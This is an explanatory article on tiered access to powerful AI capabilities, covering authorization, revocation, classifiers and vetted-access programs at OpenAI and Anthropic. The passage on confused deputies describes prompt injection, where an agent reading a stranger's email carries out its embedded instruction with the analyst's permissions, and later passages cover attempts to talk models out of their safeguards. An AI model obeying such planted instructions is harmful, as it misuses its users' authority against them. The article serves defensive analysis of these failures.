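# Tiered access to powerful AI capabilities and how authorization layers fail

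## How access to a restricted AI capability is granted and checked

Under tiered access, the developer of an AI system gives different groups of users different capabilities, or the same model with stricter or looser safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as refusals trained into the model and separate software that blocks or redirects requests. Developers use tiers mainly for cybersecurity and biology, where much of the knowledge that protects people can also harm them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The request is the same whether the user wants to repair the code or break into a system that runs it. Because refusing everyone would turn defenders away and answering everyone would help attackers, some developers have set up trusted access programs,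 which vet applicants and give those they approve a less restricted tier.

Restricting AI capabilities to authorized users is a recent idea. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed authorization for dual-use capabilities (those with both good and harmful uses) among its unsolved problems and called such proposals "currently hypothetical". The underlying mechanisms are much older, and most of the vocabulary comes from operating system designers, who faced the same problem around 1970, when many people began to share one computer.

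Tiered access differs from staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a small group first and to everyone later. Staged release eventually gives all users the same access and only delays it for some of them. Under tiered access, users' access differs for as long as the developer maintains the restriction. A program can do both. In its program, OpenAI tied permission to identity but also promised defenders its most capable models "first", reasoning that several providers would soon offer similar models to everybody.

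A developer cannot enforce access tiers on a model once its weights are openly released. The weights are the file of numbers that makes the model work, and anyone who has the file can run the model without permission. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) is named for the alternative, which is to let people use an AI system through a controlled service instead of giving them the model. Shevlane points out that someone who has shared information cannot take it back or stop the recipients from passing it on. Recipients can also retrain an open model until it no longer refuses requests. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can still cut off a user's access.

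### One request, from application to revocation

A hospital's security team might learn of a new flaw in its patient records software and want a model to help write a test of whether an intruder could use the flaw against the hospital's server. The model would refuse on the developer's public tier, because a working test of this kind is also a working attack. The hospital would then apply for the developer's cyber tier.

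The developer then vets the application by checking who the applicant is and deciding whether to trust it with the capability. If the applicant is a hospital, the developer checks whether it exists, whether the person who filled in the form speaks for it, and whether a hospital would plausibly want this capability. OpenAI may ask applicants to its program, Daybreak, about their organization and the defensive work they have in mind. A developer can look up some of the answers but has to take others on trust. The contract helps with those, since OpenAI's terms make false information on the intake form a material breach.

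If the hospital passes, the developer records an entitlement, a permission that links an account, group or project to a capability. The developer may vet the hospital only once, but the software checks the entitlement at every request, so a reviewer's mistake affects every request until somebody corrects the record. Even after approval, OpenAI keeps the looser safeguards off until the customer's own administrator enables them for particular staff or projects, so the hospital decides which of its employees to trust.

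On Monday an analyst sends the request. Authentication checks that it comes from the account it claims to come from, using a credential such as a password, a passkey, or an API key (a secret string that a program sends with its requests). The distinction between this check and the next one was already standard in 1975, when *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, separated verifying who makes a request from granting access. Authentication shows that the sender holds the analyst's credential. How reliably this identifies the analyst depends on how hard the credential is to steal, and OpenAI requires individual members of its program to register a physical security key.

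Authorization then determines whether the authenticated account is allowed to make the request. Here, the software finds an entitlement that covers this analyst, this project and the cyber tier. If a billing clerk at the same hospital had sent the same request, authentication would have succeeded but authorization would have failed. The authorization layer consists of the rules, records and software that make and enforce these decisions.

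The model's safeguards apply only after these checks, and they screen the content of the request. Approval loosens the safeguards but doesn't remove them. OpenAI warns approved customers that a request may still be blocked if it looks high-risk or too ambiguous. If the analyst switches from the hospital's server to a neighboring clinic's, the account, project and tier stay the same, so the authorization layer won't block the request. Only the safeguards could block it, and only if something in the request reveals whose server it is.

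Logging records who made a request, when, under which entitlement, and what the model answered. It doesn't affect whether a request is granted, but any later investigation depends on it. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that holds permissions a "principal" and describe it as the unit of accountability in a computer system. If five analysts share one API key, the key is the principal, and the log cannot show which of them made a request. Saltzer and Schroeder also doubted that records could replace prevention, since a clever intruder may alter the records too. With an AI model, the user usually has the answer before anyone reads the log.

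In spring the analyst takes another job, so their access has to be revoked. Revocation means withdrawing an entitlement or credential so that it no longer works anywhere. Saltzer and Schroeder described a difficult case in which an owner withdraws access to a file while somebody is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off may do damage. Revoking an AI agent's access halfway through a night of testing raises the same problem. Changes also take time to spread through a large service (OpenAI tells API customers to allow up to about 15 minutes), and revocation doesn't affect answers the analyst has already saved.

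### The access matrix

People usually record who may do what in a table. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes this table as an access matrix, with a row for each party that acts and a column for each thing that needs protection. Each cell lists the actions that party may take on that thing. Here is a small one for the hospital and the clinic, which has joined the same program.

| | Use the cyber tier in the hospital's project | Use the cyber tier in the clinic's project | Change who has the cyber tier at the hospital |
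|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital analyst** | yes | no | no |
| **Hospital administrator** | no | no | yes |
| **Clinic analyst** | no | yes | no |

Each "yes" is an entitlement. Under the principle of least privilege, each account should hold only the permissions its work needs. The administrator has a "no" in the first column because granting access to the cyber tier does not require using it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that narrow permissions limit the damage from an accident or error, and that fewer programs need an audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege.

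Privilege escalation means gaining permissions beyond those one was granted. In vertical escalation, the user takes a higher role, as when the hospital analyst finds a way to act as the administrator and change who has the tier. In horizontal escalation, the user keeps the same role but reaches someone else's resources, as when the analyst gets into the clinic's project and reads the clinic's test results. Horizontal escalation can be harder to notice, because the developer expects to see an analyst using the cyber tier.

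A table like this can also mislead, because it doesn't show who could give themselves access. The administrator has no entitlement to the cyber tier but could create one in a minute. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the problem by asking whether there is any way a user named O'Hara could get at a certain file. To answer, one has to check whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara may change the list of those who do, whether O'Hara may change who may change that list, and so on.

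Large services do not store the whole matrix, since most of its cells would be empty. Lampson describes two more compact forms. A system can attach an access control list to each protected resource, naming the users who may access it. Or it can give each user a set of unforgeable tickets, which the older literature calls "capabilities", a sense unrelated to what an AI model can do. The choice matters for revocation. Access control lists make it easy to find out who can use the cyber tier, but finding everything a departing analyst can still reach means searching every list.

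### How the checks should work

Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, which they offered more as warnings than as absolute rules, matter most for tiered access. The first is denial by default, which they call "fail-safe defaults" and credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. The system starts from no access and lists the conditions for granting it. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If the developer forgets to put the hospital analyst on a list of permitted users, the analyst complains the same morning. If the developer instead keeps a list of excluded users and forgets the billing clerk, the clerk has access and nobody has a reason to report it.

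The other is complete mediation, which requires a check on every request, whatever route it takes. The analyst might reach the same model through a chat window, a coding tool, the API or a cloud reseller, and a single unchecked route is enough to bypass the checks on the others. Saltzer and Schroeder extend the principle to startup, recovery and maintenance, when people are tempted to suspend the rules. They are also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A service that checks the analyst at nine and relies on the result until evening will keep granting access all day, even if the hospital dismisses the analyst at ten. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become a staple of the field while complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

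Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, concentrated on the malicious user who has legitimate access to the system. In a trusted access program, that user is the applicant whom vetting should have turned down. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof. It must always run, because any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security machinery and needs the same scrutiny. It must also be small enough for people to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

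The last condition was the hardest to meet. Anderson's example of a system that failed it was a Honeywell operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Anderson argues that attempts to break in cannot replace analysis, because if a team of testers fails, the system's security is still unknown. A reference monitor also presupposes, as Anderson acknowledges, that the system has correctly identified all its users, so it does not protect against a stolen password.

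Even a perfect monitor can approve the wrong thing. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran Tymshare's compiler to translate their code. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing file. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

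The compiler held authority from both the customer and the company and could not indicate which it was using, so no check failed. Tymshare's programmers let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy proposed an unforgeable ticket that both names a file and grants permission to write to it. The customer could then have passed on only a permission they already held.

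AI agents have made the confused deputy a current problem. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies because they only predict the next piece of text, without separating instructions from data. If the hospital's agent reads a stranger's email that contains an instruction, it may carry out that instruction with the analyst's permissions. Training can make this rarer, but David C doubts that anything will rule it out and prefers fixed limits outside the model. One simple limit is to reduce the agent's privileges to the stranger's while it handles the stranger's text.

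### Where AI strains the model

These mechanisms all work by matching names. A rule that protects the billing file identifies it by name, so software can compare that name with the one in a request. Software can't check a rule against "help with an attack" this way, because whether a request breaks the rule depends on what the request means and what the user intends. Saltzer and Schroeder knew of protection based on content but left it out of their tutorial. Their example was a rule that opened only the salaries below $15,000 in a file, which software could still check by comparing numbers.

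*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) considers a harder case, a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. Both a student and someone who wants to modify a virus to escape the immune system might ask it. Wybitul argues that the harm depends on who is asking and why. A system that infers these from the conversation relies on what users write about themselves, which they can make up.

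Developers use classifiers to assess the meaning of requests and replies. Anthropic describes these as smaller automated AI systems that detect when a user asks for something in a restricted area or when the model produces something harmful. Their assessments are estimates. *Exstill* (2026), which reviews how leading developers screen their traffic, describes an Anthropic classifier that scores a reply piece by piece as the model writes it and halts the reply if the score crosses a threshold. Choosing the threshold involves a tradeoff, because a stricter setting catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" that it can widen or narrow.

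Error rates are therefore part of the design. *Exstill* reports that in Anthropic's early tests, classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attempts to talk the model out of its safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. This was a large improvement, but if a file system let through 4.4% of forbidden requests, its developers would treat that as a bug to fix.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of questions from a general chemistry test but 26.05% of those from a much harder one. Larger classifiers did better, so the paper attributes the errors more to the classifiers' limited ability than to a flaw in the approach. But vetted users are likely to ask expert questions, so an early classifier that had no information about who was asking would have obstructed the people trusted access programs are meant to serve.

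Classifiers meet only some of the old requirements for access control. Anthropic runs its checks on every user request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, which is complete mediation in form, but each check only estimates whether the request should be allowed. Classifiers cannot meet Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to test completely, because no one can list every way to phrase a request for help with an attack.

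Wybitul proposes combining the two kinds of control. A classifier would assign the model's output to a category, such as a branch of pathogen biology with a given level of risk, and ordinary software would then check whether the user holds the credential for that category. The system would refuse by default in the gray zone. An identity check might give access to moderate-risk categories, and a biosafety certificate to high-risk ones. The lookup in the access matrix is as exact as before, but the classifier can put a request in the wrong column, and the lookup then returns the wrong answer. Verified identity supplies some of the information that the text lacks, and it is much harder to fake than a sentence in a chat. However, it is weaker as evidence of the user's purpose. A hospital analyst who plans to sell what the test reveals has the same entitlement as a colleague who plans to fix the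 server, and may send the same request.

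## What structured-access proposals promise and what they assume

People who propose restricting access to AI capabilities mostly write about who should have access, and much less about the authorization layer that would have to enforce those decisions. Some assume that the layer works. That assumption now matters in practice, because at least one developer counts restricted access among the reasons a dangerous model may be safe to release.

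### Use without possession

GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was an early example of structured access when Shevlane's chapter appeared in 2022. Approved customers could use it over the internet but could not download it. Shevlane compares the arrangement to a keycard that opens some of the rooms in a building. Customers can use the tool but never receive the information needed to build another.

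This gives the developer two duties. First, it must restrict how people use the system, either in software or by procedure. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical texts from the training data or turn away applicants who plan to use it for diagnosis. Second, the developer must stop users from getting around these restrictions by altering the model or making their own version. Keeping the weights on its own servers achieves most of this. But customers can still train a copy on the model's answers, so Shevlane suggests capping queries.

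Shevlane's argument against publishing only part of a system draws on DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. Its developers feared offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it fully. Offering a model as a service allows finer distinctions. OpenAI sorted applications of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe, those it banned and those it judged case by case, and Shevlane notes that a developer could also offer different tiers to different kinds of user.

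The developer makes these decisions by default. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane suggests handing them to a neutral third party, possibly followed by government regulation.

Shevlane takes more for granted about logins. A service's advantage over a shared file depends partly on making users log in, but users can share logins as well as files, or have them stolen. The developer can cancel a shared or stolen login only if it notices that the wrong person is using it.

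### Favoring the defenders

Shevlane wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. By 2025 some policy researchers also worried that restrictions would leave defenders worse equipped than attackers, who can steal models, build their own or use open ones slightly behind the best. Under their strategy, differential access, a developer restricts a capability while actively providing it to the people who protect computer systems.

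The developer first measures the model's cyber skills, on a scale that runs from none to those of a well-funded state. If the model scores 2 in one area and 5 in another, the 5 counts. The result points to one of three approaches. A developer can promote access to weaker capabilities, by releasing them openly and subsidizing defenders who adopt them. It can manage access to stronger ones, by vetting users and sorting them into tiers. For the most dangerous, it can deny access by default and admit only a few defenders. (This is a narrower sense of the phrase than Saltzer and Schroeder's.)

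Proponents would rank defenders by how securely they can handle a capability and how much other people depend on them. A major maker of operating systems might get the full model with minimal safeguards. An independent researcher might get help with a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real, but not with a plan for attacking a particular target. Everyone else would get the model with its ordinary safeguards. Hospitals are hard to rank because many people depend on them, but few hospitals have the staff to handle a powerful attack tool. Proponents would mostly help them indirectly, through their software suppliers and security firms. With the most capable models, the operator might run simulated attacks on a defender's behalf, so that the defender has no account to steal.

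The developer usually decides who qualifies, though an outside body could do the vetting if the developer lacks the expertise or the applicant is a competitor. Three groups of technical controls then enforce the decision:

- Identity and authentication controls cover the application, the background checks and the login. For the most dangerous models, they might confine use to secured terminals inside guarded buildings.
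- Capability controls determine what an approved user can do. A developer can limit general features, such as the number of requests, or specifically cyber ones, such as access to a command line. It can also supply a narrower model without, say, skills in biology, so that a thief who gets in through a security firm gets only the cyber skills.
- Monitoring records who logs in, when and how often, and sometimes what they ask.

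Monitoring looks like the hardest of these to get right. A security firm's requests may describe its clients' unrepaired flaws, so the firm has good reasons to hide those requests from the developer. Encryption that allows data to be analyzed without being revealed might ease this conflict, but a developer can win customers more simply by monitoring less than its rivals. The ranking also relies on good security as a sign of a safe user. A firm that guards its credentials well is less likely to lose them to an outsider, but one of its own employees may still misuse the tool.

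### Openness that falls as capability rises

Differential access leaves developers largely in charge. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want regulating bodies to define and administer the tiers instead. They envision national AI safety institutes and an international standards body like the one that publishes the internet's protocols. Under their rule, access should become narrower and more conditional as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase.

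| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Weights | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. AI for Learning** | Teaching and AI literacy | Anyone, even anonymously | Open | None required |
| **2. AI for Exploration** | Research, development and experiments | Registered users, with stricter checks as capability rises | Open or gated | Users' identity and usage |
| **3. Full-Scale Frontier AI** | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organizations with approved purposes | Not public | Identity, full logs and provenance |

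Four scores determine a system's tier. They are its capability *C*, its autonomy *A*, the consequences of failure in its domain *D*, and an indicator *S* that combines declared use with demonstrated safety. Each score points to a tier, and the system gets the highest of them:

*T* = max{*T*<sub>C</sub>(*C*), *T*<sub>A</sub>(*A*), *T*<sub>D</sub>(*D*), *T*<sub>S</sub>(*S*)}

Suppose a company sells schools a modest tutoring program that can also work for days on its own and spend money. If its autonomy is rated Tier 3 and its other three ratings are Tier 1, the program is placed in Tier 3 because the highest rating determines the tier. Developers therefore can't lower the tier by declaring a harmless purpose such as education.

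Toh and Jain also define the breadth of access *X*, which runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download the system anonymously), and a ceiling on it, *X* ≤ *B*(*C*, *A*, *D*, *S*). The ceiling cannot rise as capability, autonomy or consequences increase, and cannot fall as demonstrated safety improves. It reaches zero at a maximum capability beyond which nobody should build the system. These conditions limit which way the ceiling can move but don't set its value for a given model, so a regulator could not use them to decide whether the model should go to 50 organizations or 50,000.

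In another version, the ceiling is the widest access that keeps expected risk within a limit set by the regulator. That risk depends on the strength of control *K*, which covers identity checks, logging, revocation and repairs. But *K* is a function only of *X* and *S*. The safety indicator reflects whether usage records exist and whether the system has had incidents, but not whether revocation works or whether every route to the model has a check. A service with a badly built authorization layer would therefore look as safe as a sound one until it had an incident.

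The tiers also apply to systems, but a developer may serve the same model to the public with strict safeguards and to vetted users with looser ones. Under the highest-score rule, a frontier model belongs in Tier 3 for everybody unless the regulator counts the public safeguards as part of the system, in which case the tier is only as reliable as those safeguards.

### Access as a formal safeguard

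OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made restricted access part of the company's stated case for releasing dangerous models. Before releasing a model that crosses its "High" capability threshold, OpenAI has to address every plausible known way a malicious user could cause severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It can claim that users won't be able to get harmful help from the model, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that the people with access won't use it to cause such harm. OpenAI calls this last claim "trust-based access".

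One claim can be enough, so the whole argument may rest on whether users can be trusted. To support that claim, OpenAI lists identity verification, trusted customer relationships, measures to keep banned users from opening new accounts, and gradual release to wider groups. It proposes little testing of the claim. OpenAI suggests using expert attacks, public bounties and benchmarks to check whether a model resists attempts to talk it out of its safeguards, but it suggests only gradual release with careful monitoring for abuse to check whether users deserve trust. That evidence arrives after the users have the capability. OpenAI does mention a more direct test, in which hired attackers try to open accounts undetected, but offers it as a test of monitoring.

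An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends whether the safeguards suffice. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI never says what level of assurance would be enough. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins et al., 2025) compares what the framework permits with what it claims, and calls for governance beyond self-regulation. The critics have a point about trust-based access, because an auditor who found OpenAI's vetting careless would struggle to name the commitment it had broken.

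OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May, when it published a second document showing how its practices fit California law and the EU's code of practice. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a revision was under way because a new model, Astra, had come close to "Critical", the higher of the two thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met that threshold under the framework and required stronger safeguards. The 2025 text illustrates trust-based access only for High capability. For Critical cyber capability, it commits OpenAI to halting development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

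The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also gives staged access for vetted users as an example of a mitigation, but doesn't require it. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, describes a developer that starts with API access for registered users and widens it after successful monitoring. This is closer to staged release than to lasting tiers. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may also ignore the code and show by other means that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission was to start enforcing them a year later. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may still shape what people expect of AI developers worldwide.

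### An outside custodian

In all these arrangements except Toh and Jain's, the developer usually decides who gets access, but an outside organization can do it instead. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues studied the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to check orders for dangerous sequences. Because some of their data and code could be misused, they left the sensitive material with an independent organization, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), instead of publishing it with the paper.

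Researchers who want the material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is tiered by hazard, from summaries to working software. Approved researchers sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything. The arrangement also provides for declassifying material when the danger has passed, and for a successor if IBBIS can no longer do the job.

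This takes the decision away from people with something to sell. It also suits a small number of applications that experts can read one by one, so a service that handles requests around the clock can't copy it. But IBBIS hands over files, which in Shevlane's terms is selective disclosure of information rather than structured access. If an approved researcher turns out to be careless, IBBIS can refuse the next request and invoke the agreement, but it can't take back the files.

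### Objections and replies

Whoever controls access gains power over other people's work. Shevlane acknowledges that a company selling AI services may have commercial reasons to decide badly, and that there may be nobody to hold it to account. One reply is that governments can set the rules and leave companies to apply them, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. Shevlane also doubts that publishing a model would spread power. Each user could use the model but would have no say over how others used it, and those who already have power might benefit most. Shevlane gives the example of handcuffs. Making them widely available mainly helps the police, who have the legal authority to use them.

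The analogy works for surveillance software, which an employee can hardly use against the boss. It works less well for cyber defense, since a hospital needs no special authority to look for flaws in its own server. Government involvement does not disperse power by itself, and in 2026 the US government had a say in who got access. Toh and Jain concede that restrictions concentrate frontier capability in fewer hands. They hope that a broad Tier 2, along with Tier 3 access for vetted researchers and auditors, will keep this drawback manageable.

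Supporters of tiered access, like its opponents, worry that it will exclude legitimate users. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes tiers based on each tool's risk, with criteria for deciding which users are legitimate and practices for verifying them. After interviews with more than 20 experts, NTI also included balancing security against equitable access as a principle. This balance is hard to achieve because a reviewer can look up an American hospital in minutes but may find no comparable register for a small laboratory abroad, and then has to either guess or refuse. Proponents of differential access would reach small defenders through their suppliers, which helps with widely used software but less with whatever a hospital has built or configured for itself.

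Vetting also slows legitimate work. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia post, praises NTI's framework but asks how a proposed system of security levels for biological data would have worked early in the outbreak. An emergency strains any vetting process because many people with good reasons apply at once, some from institutions the reviewer has never heard of. Toh and Jain reply that their restrictions fall mainly on the most capable systems and leave educational ones alone. That is a fair point, but it doesn't help a vaccine researcher who urgently needs access to the top tier.

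Delay does more harm if the restriction is temporary. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan predicts that frontier cyber capabilities are unlikely to stay with a few American labs for long, and Toh and Jain expect that some weights will leak and that some developers will publish theirs regardless. On this view, tiered access mostly gives defenders time to prepare, and they lose some of that time while they wait for approval.

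### What the cases can test

Most of these replies concern who should decide and how generously. They leave open a set of assumptions about whether a decision, once made, holds:

1. Vetting can identify the people who would misuse a capability, and those who pass remain trustworthy afterward. OpenAI's trust-based claim depends on this more than any other proposal does.
2. The person sending a request is the person the developer approved, rather than someone who borrowed, bought or stole a credential.
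3. The recorded entitlements match what the reviewer decided, and nobody can widen their own.
4. Every route to the model has the same check, including routes through resellers, contractors and test systems.
5. The safeguards can tell which requests belong to the restricted tier.
6. Somebody notices misuse in time to limit the harm, even when customers have good reasons to keep their requests private.
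7. Revocation takes effect everywhere, and soon enough to matter.
8. Whoever decides is willing to refuse a paying customer or a powerful applicant, and outsiders can find out whether this happens.
9. The capability stays scarce for long enough that defenders gain something from getting it first.

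## Claude Fable and Claude Mythos: one model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together in June 2026. They are the same model at the same price. Fable went on general sale with strict safeguards, while Mythos went only to users Anthropic had vetted, with some of those safeguards lifted.

Anthropic was more cautious with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. In April it gave the model only to a small group of defenders and makers of critical software, under a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic hoped to offer the same capabilities to all its users once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse, and Fable was the result. Access to the restricted capabilities now depends on a classifier's estimate of what a request means and on a record of which accounts get looser classifiers, and either can be wrong.

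### What happens to a flagged request

Suppose the hospital analyst, still on the public tier, asks Fable to write the test attack. A classifier flags the request, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time of the launch, responds instead of Fable. The analyst sees a notice about the switch. Opus has its own safeguards, so it may refuse.

At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers, often through fake accounts). The cybersecurity classifiers looked for exploits (working attacks on a flaw) and other steps of an intrusion, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next. *Behold Mythos!*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Fable gave degraded answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI.

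The biology classifiers were the broadest. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure that this was enough. In one test, its models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They outperformed specialized protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Researchers use this virus to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Fable therefore passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus.

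A fallback is less disruptive to a wrongly flagged user than a refusal, which makes strict classifiers more tolerable. Anthropic found that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and it considers Fable's performance in the rest effectively the same as that of Mythos. The rate for a particular user depends on their work. A teacher who plans lessons with Fable might never see a fallback, while a virologist would have seen one in almost every working session.

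### From version 5 to version 5.2

Fable has stayed on sale since its launch, apart from a suspension in June that involved US export controls. Anthropic has narrowed Fable's safeguards in steps, starting with biology in August. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, described harmless uses in detail, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable could now explain lab results and symptoms, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable's launch by weeks or months.

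Cybersecurity followed in September, when Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the public model could now look for vulnerabilities in software. Requests to write exploits, do penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) or scan compiled programs for flaws still went to Opus. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Anthropic had a commercial reason to hurry. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, whose company routes AI requests, says that some of its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

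The 60% figure is ambiguous. Anthropic describes it once as a fall in false positives and once as a fall in interventions, and the two match only if every intervention that disappeared had been a mistake. Part of the fall also came from a change of policy. Searching for vulnerabilities no longer triggers the classifier, so some of the fall would have happened even if the classifier had become no more accurate. The 85% figure for biology is also ambiguous, because in August it referred to biology fallbacks in general and in September to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

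Neither number measures how many harmful requests the new classifiers miss. Anthropic and outside testers found no universal way around Fable 5's safeguards and no critical one around Fable 5.1's, though Anthropic thinks ruling out such methods is probably impossible.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November with the same structure. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, while developers who use the API have to configure the fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives some idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance in ordinary work. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and the difference came from tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards.

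The same table may explain why flagged cybersecurity requests still go to such an old model. Without safeguards, the newer Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity benchmark where Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. A fallback reduces risk only if the model that takes over is weaker or has good safeguards of its own. As its cheaper models improve, Anthropic must either keep an old one in service as the fallback or rely on another set of classifiers.

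On November 30, three weeks after the release of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the AI safety community, once Anthropic's closest ally, had been increasingly critical of the company. The design of Fable and Mythos can also delay a release on its own. If the public and the vetted users share a model, the public version can't come out until its classifiers are good enough, however well the model performs.

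### Who gets the looser safeguards

Anthropic runs two vetting programs, one for security work and one for the life sciences. The security program initially covered Opus and Sonnet, a smaller Claude model, and had a single level of access. Since October it has also covered Mythos and has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
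|---|---|---|---|
| **Work it covers** | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Authorized break-in tests, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| **Who may apply** | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| **Approved users** | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
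| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The hospital's request falls close to the line between Defense Access, which covers confirming that a flaw is real, and Red Team Access, which covers developing an exploit. A working test of the flaw may do both. Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most operators of critical infrastructure.

To prove who they are, individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organizations give their legal name, address and registration number. A company's internal attack team must also document its security program and show evidence of its skill, such as professional certifications or published research. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It also asks organizations to attest to their own security. For Defense Access, they must attest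 that they use multi-factor login and replace API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, they will need phishing-resistant login and can't use long-lived keys. The higher tiers also require background checks and company-controlled devices.

Anthropic may turn away even a genuine organization. The grounds it listed in October include a main business outside defense, a legal environment in which somebody could force the organization to hand over access, and customers who are mostly military, intelligence or law enforcement agencies. The US government takes part in reviewing every organization for Specialized Access, though Glasswing members move into that tier without a new approval for current models.

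As in OpenAI's program, most approved business customers get access only after an administrator assigns the tier to a role or to a workspace, which is a separate area within the customer's account. Smaller companies on Anthropic's Team plan can't divide access this way, so approval there covers every user. On the API, each administrator of the organization counts toward the limits of 75 and 25, which makes sense because administrators could grant themselves access. Exceeding the limit triggers denial by default, so all the organization's workspaces lose access until it is back under the limit.

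The security program changes only the cybersecurity safeguards. A penetration tester with Red Team Access who asks about virology still faces the same biology safeguards. Some uses are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and election interference. Approved users may still run into refusals of permitted work while Anthropic refines its classifiers.

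The Life Sciences Verification Program, by contrast, loosens the safeguards on biology and leaves the others, including those on cybersecurity, in place. It is meant for professionals in research and development. By August Anthropic had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the US government, while other researchers in biology and chemistry still had to use Opus. By November life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

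In June, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards altogether for biologists. By September, it was instead describing safeguards "designed for professional research and development activities." Cybersecurity access changed in a similar way. Glasswing members began with the safeguards lifted, while newer members get one of three adjusted sets. "Mythos" no longer refers to a single configuration, so an auditor can't tell what an account can do just from knowing that it has Mythos access.

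### Results without the model

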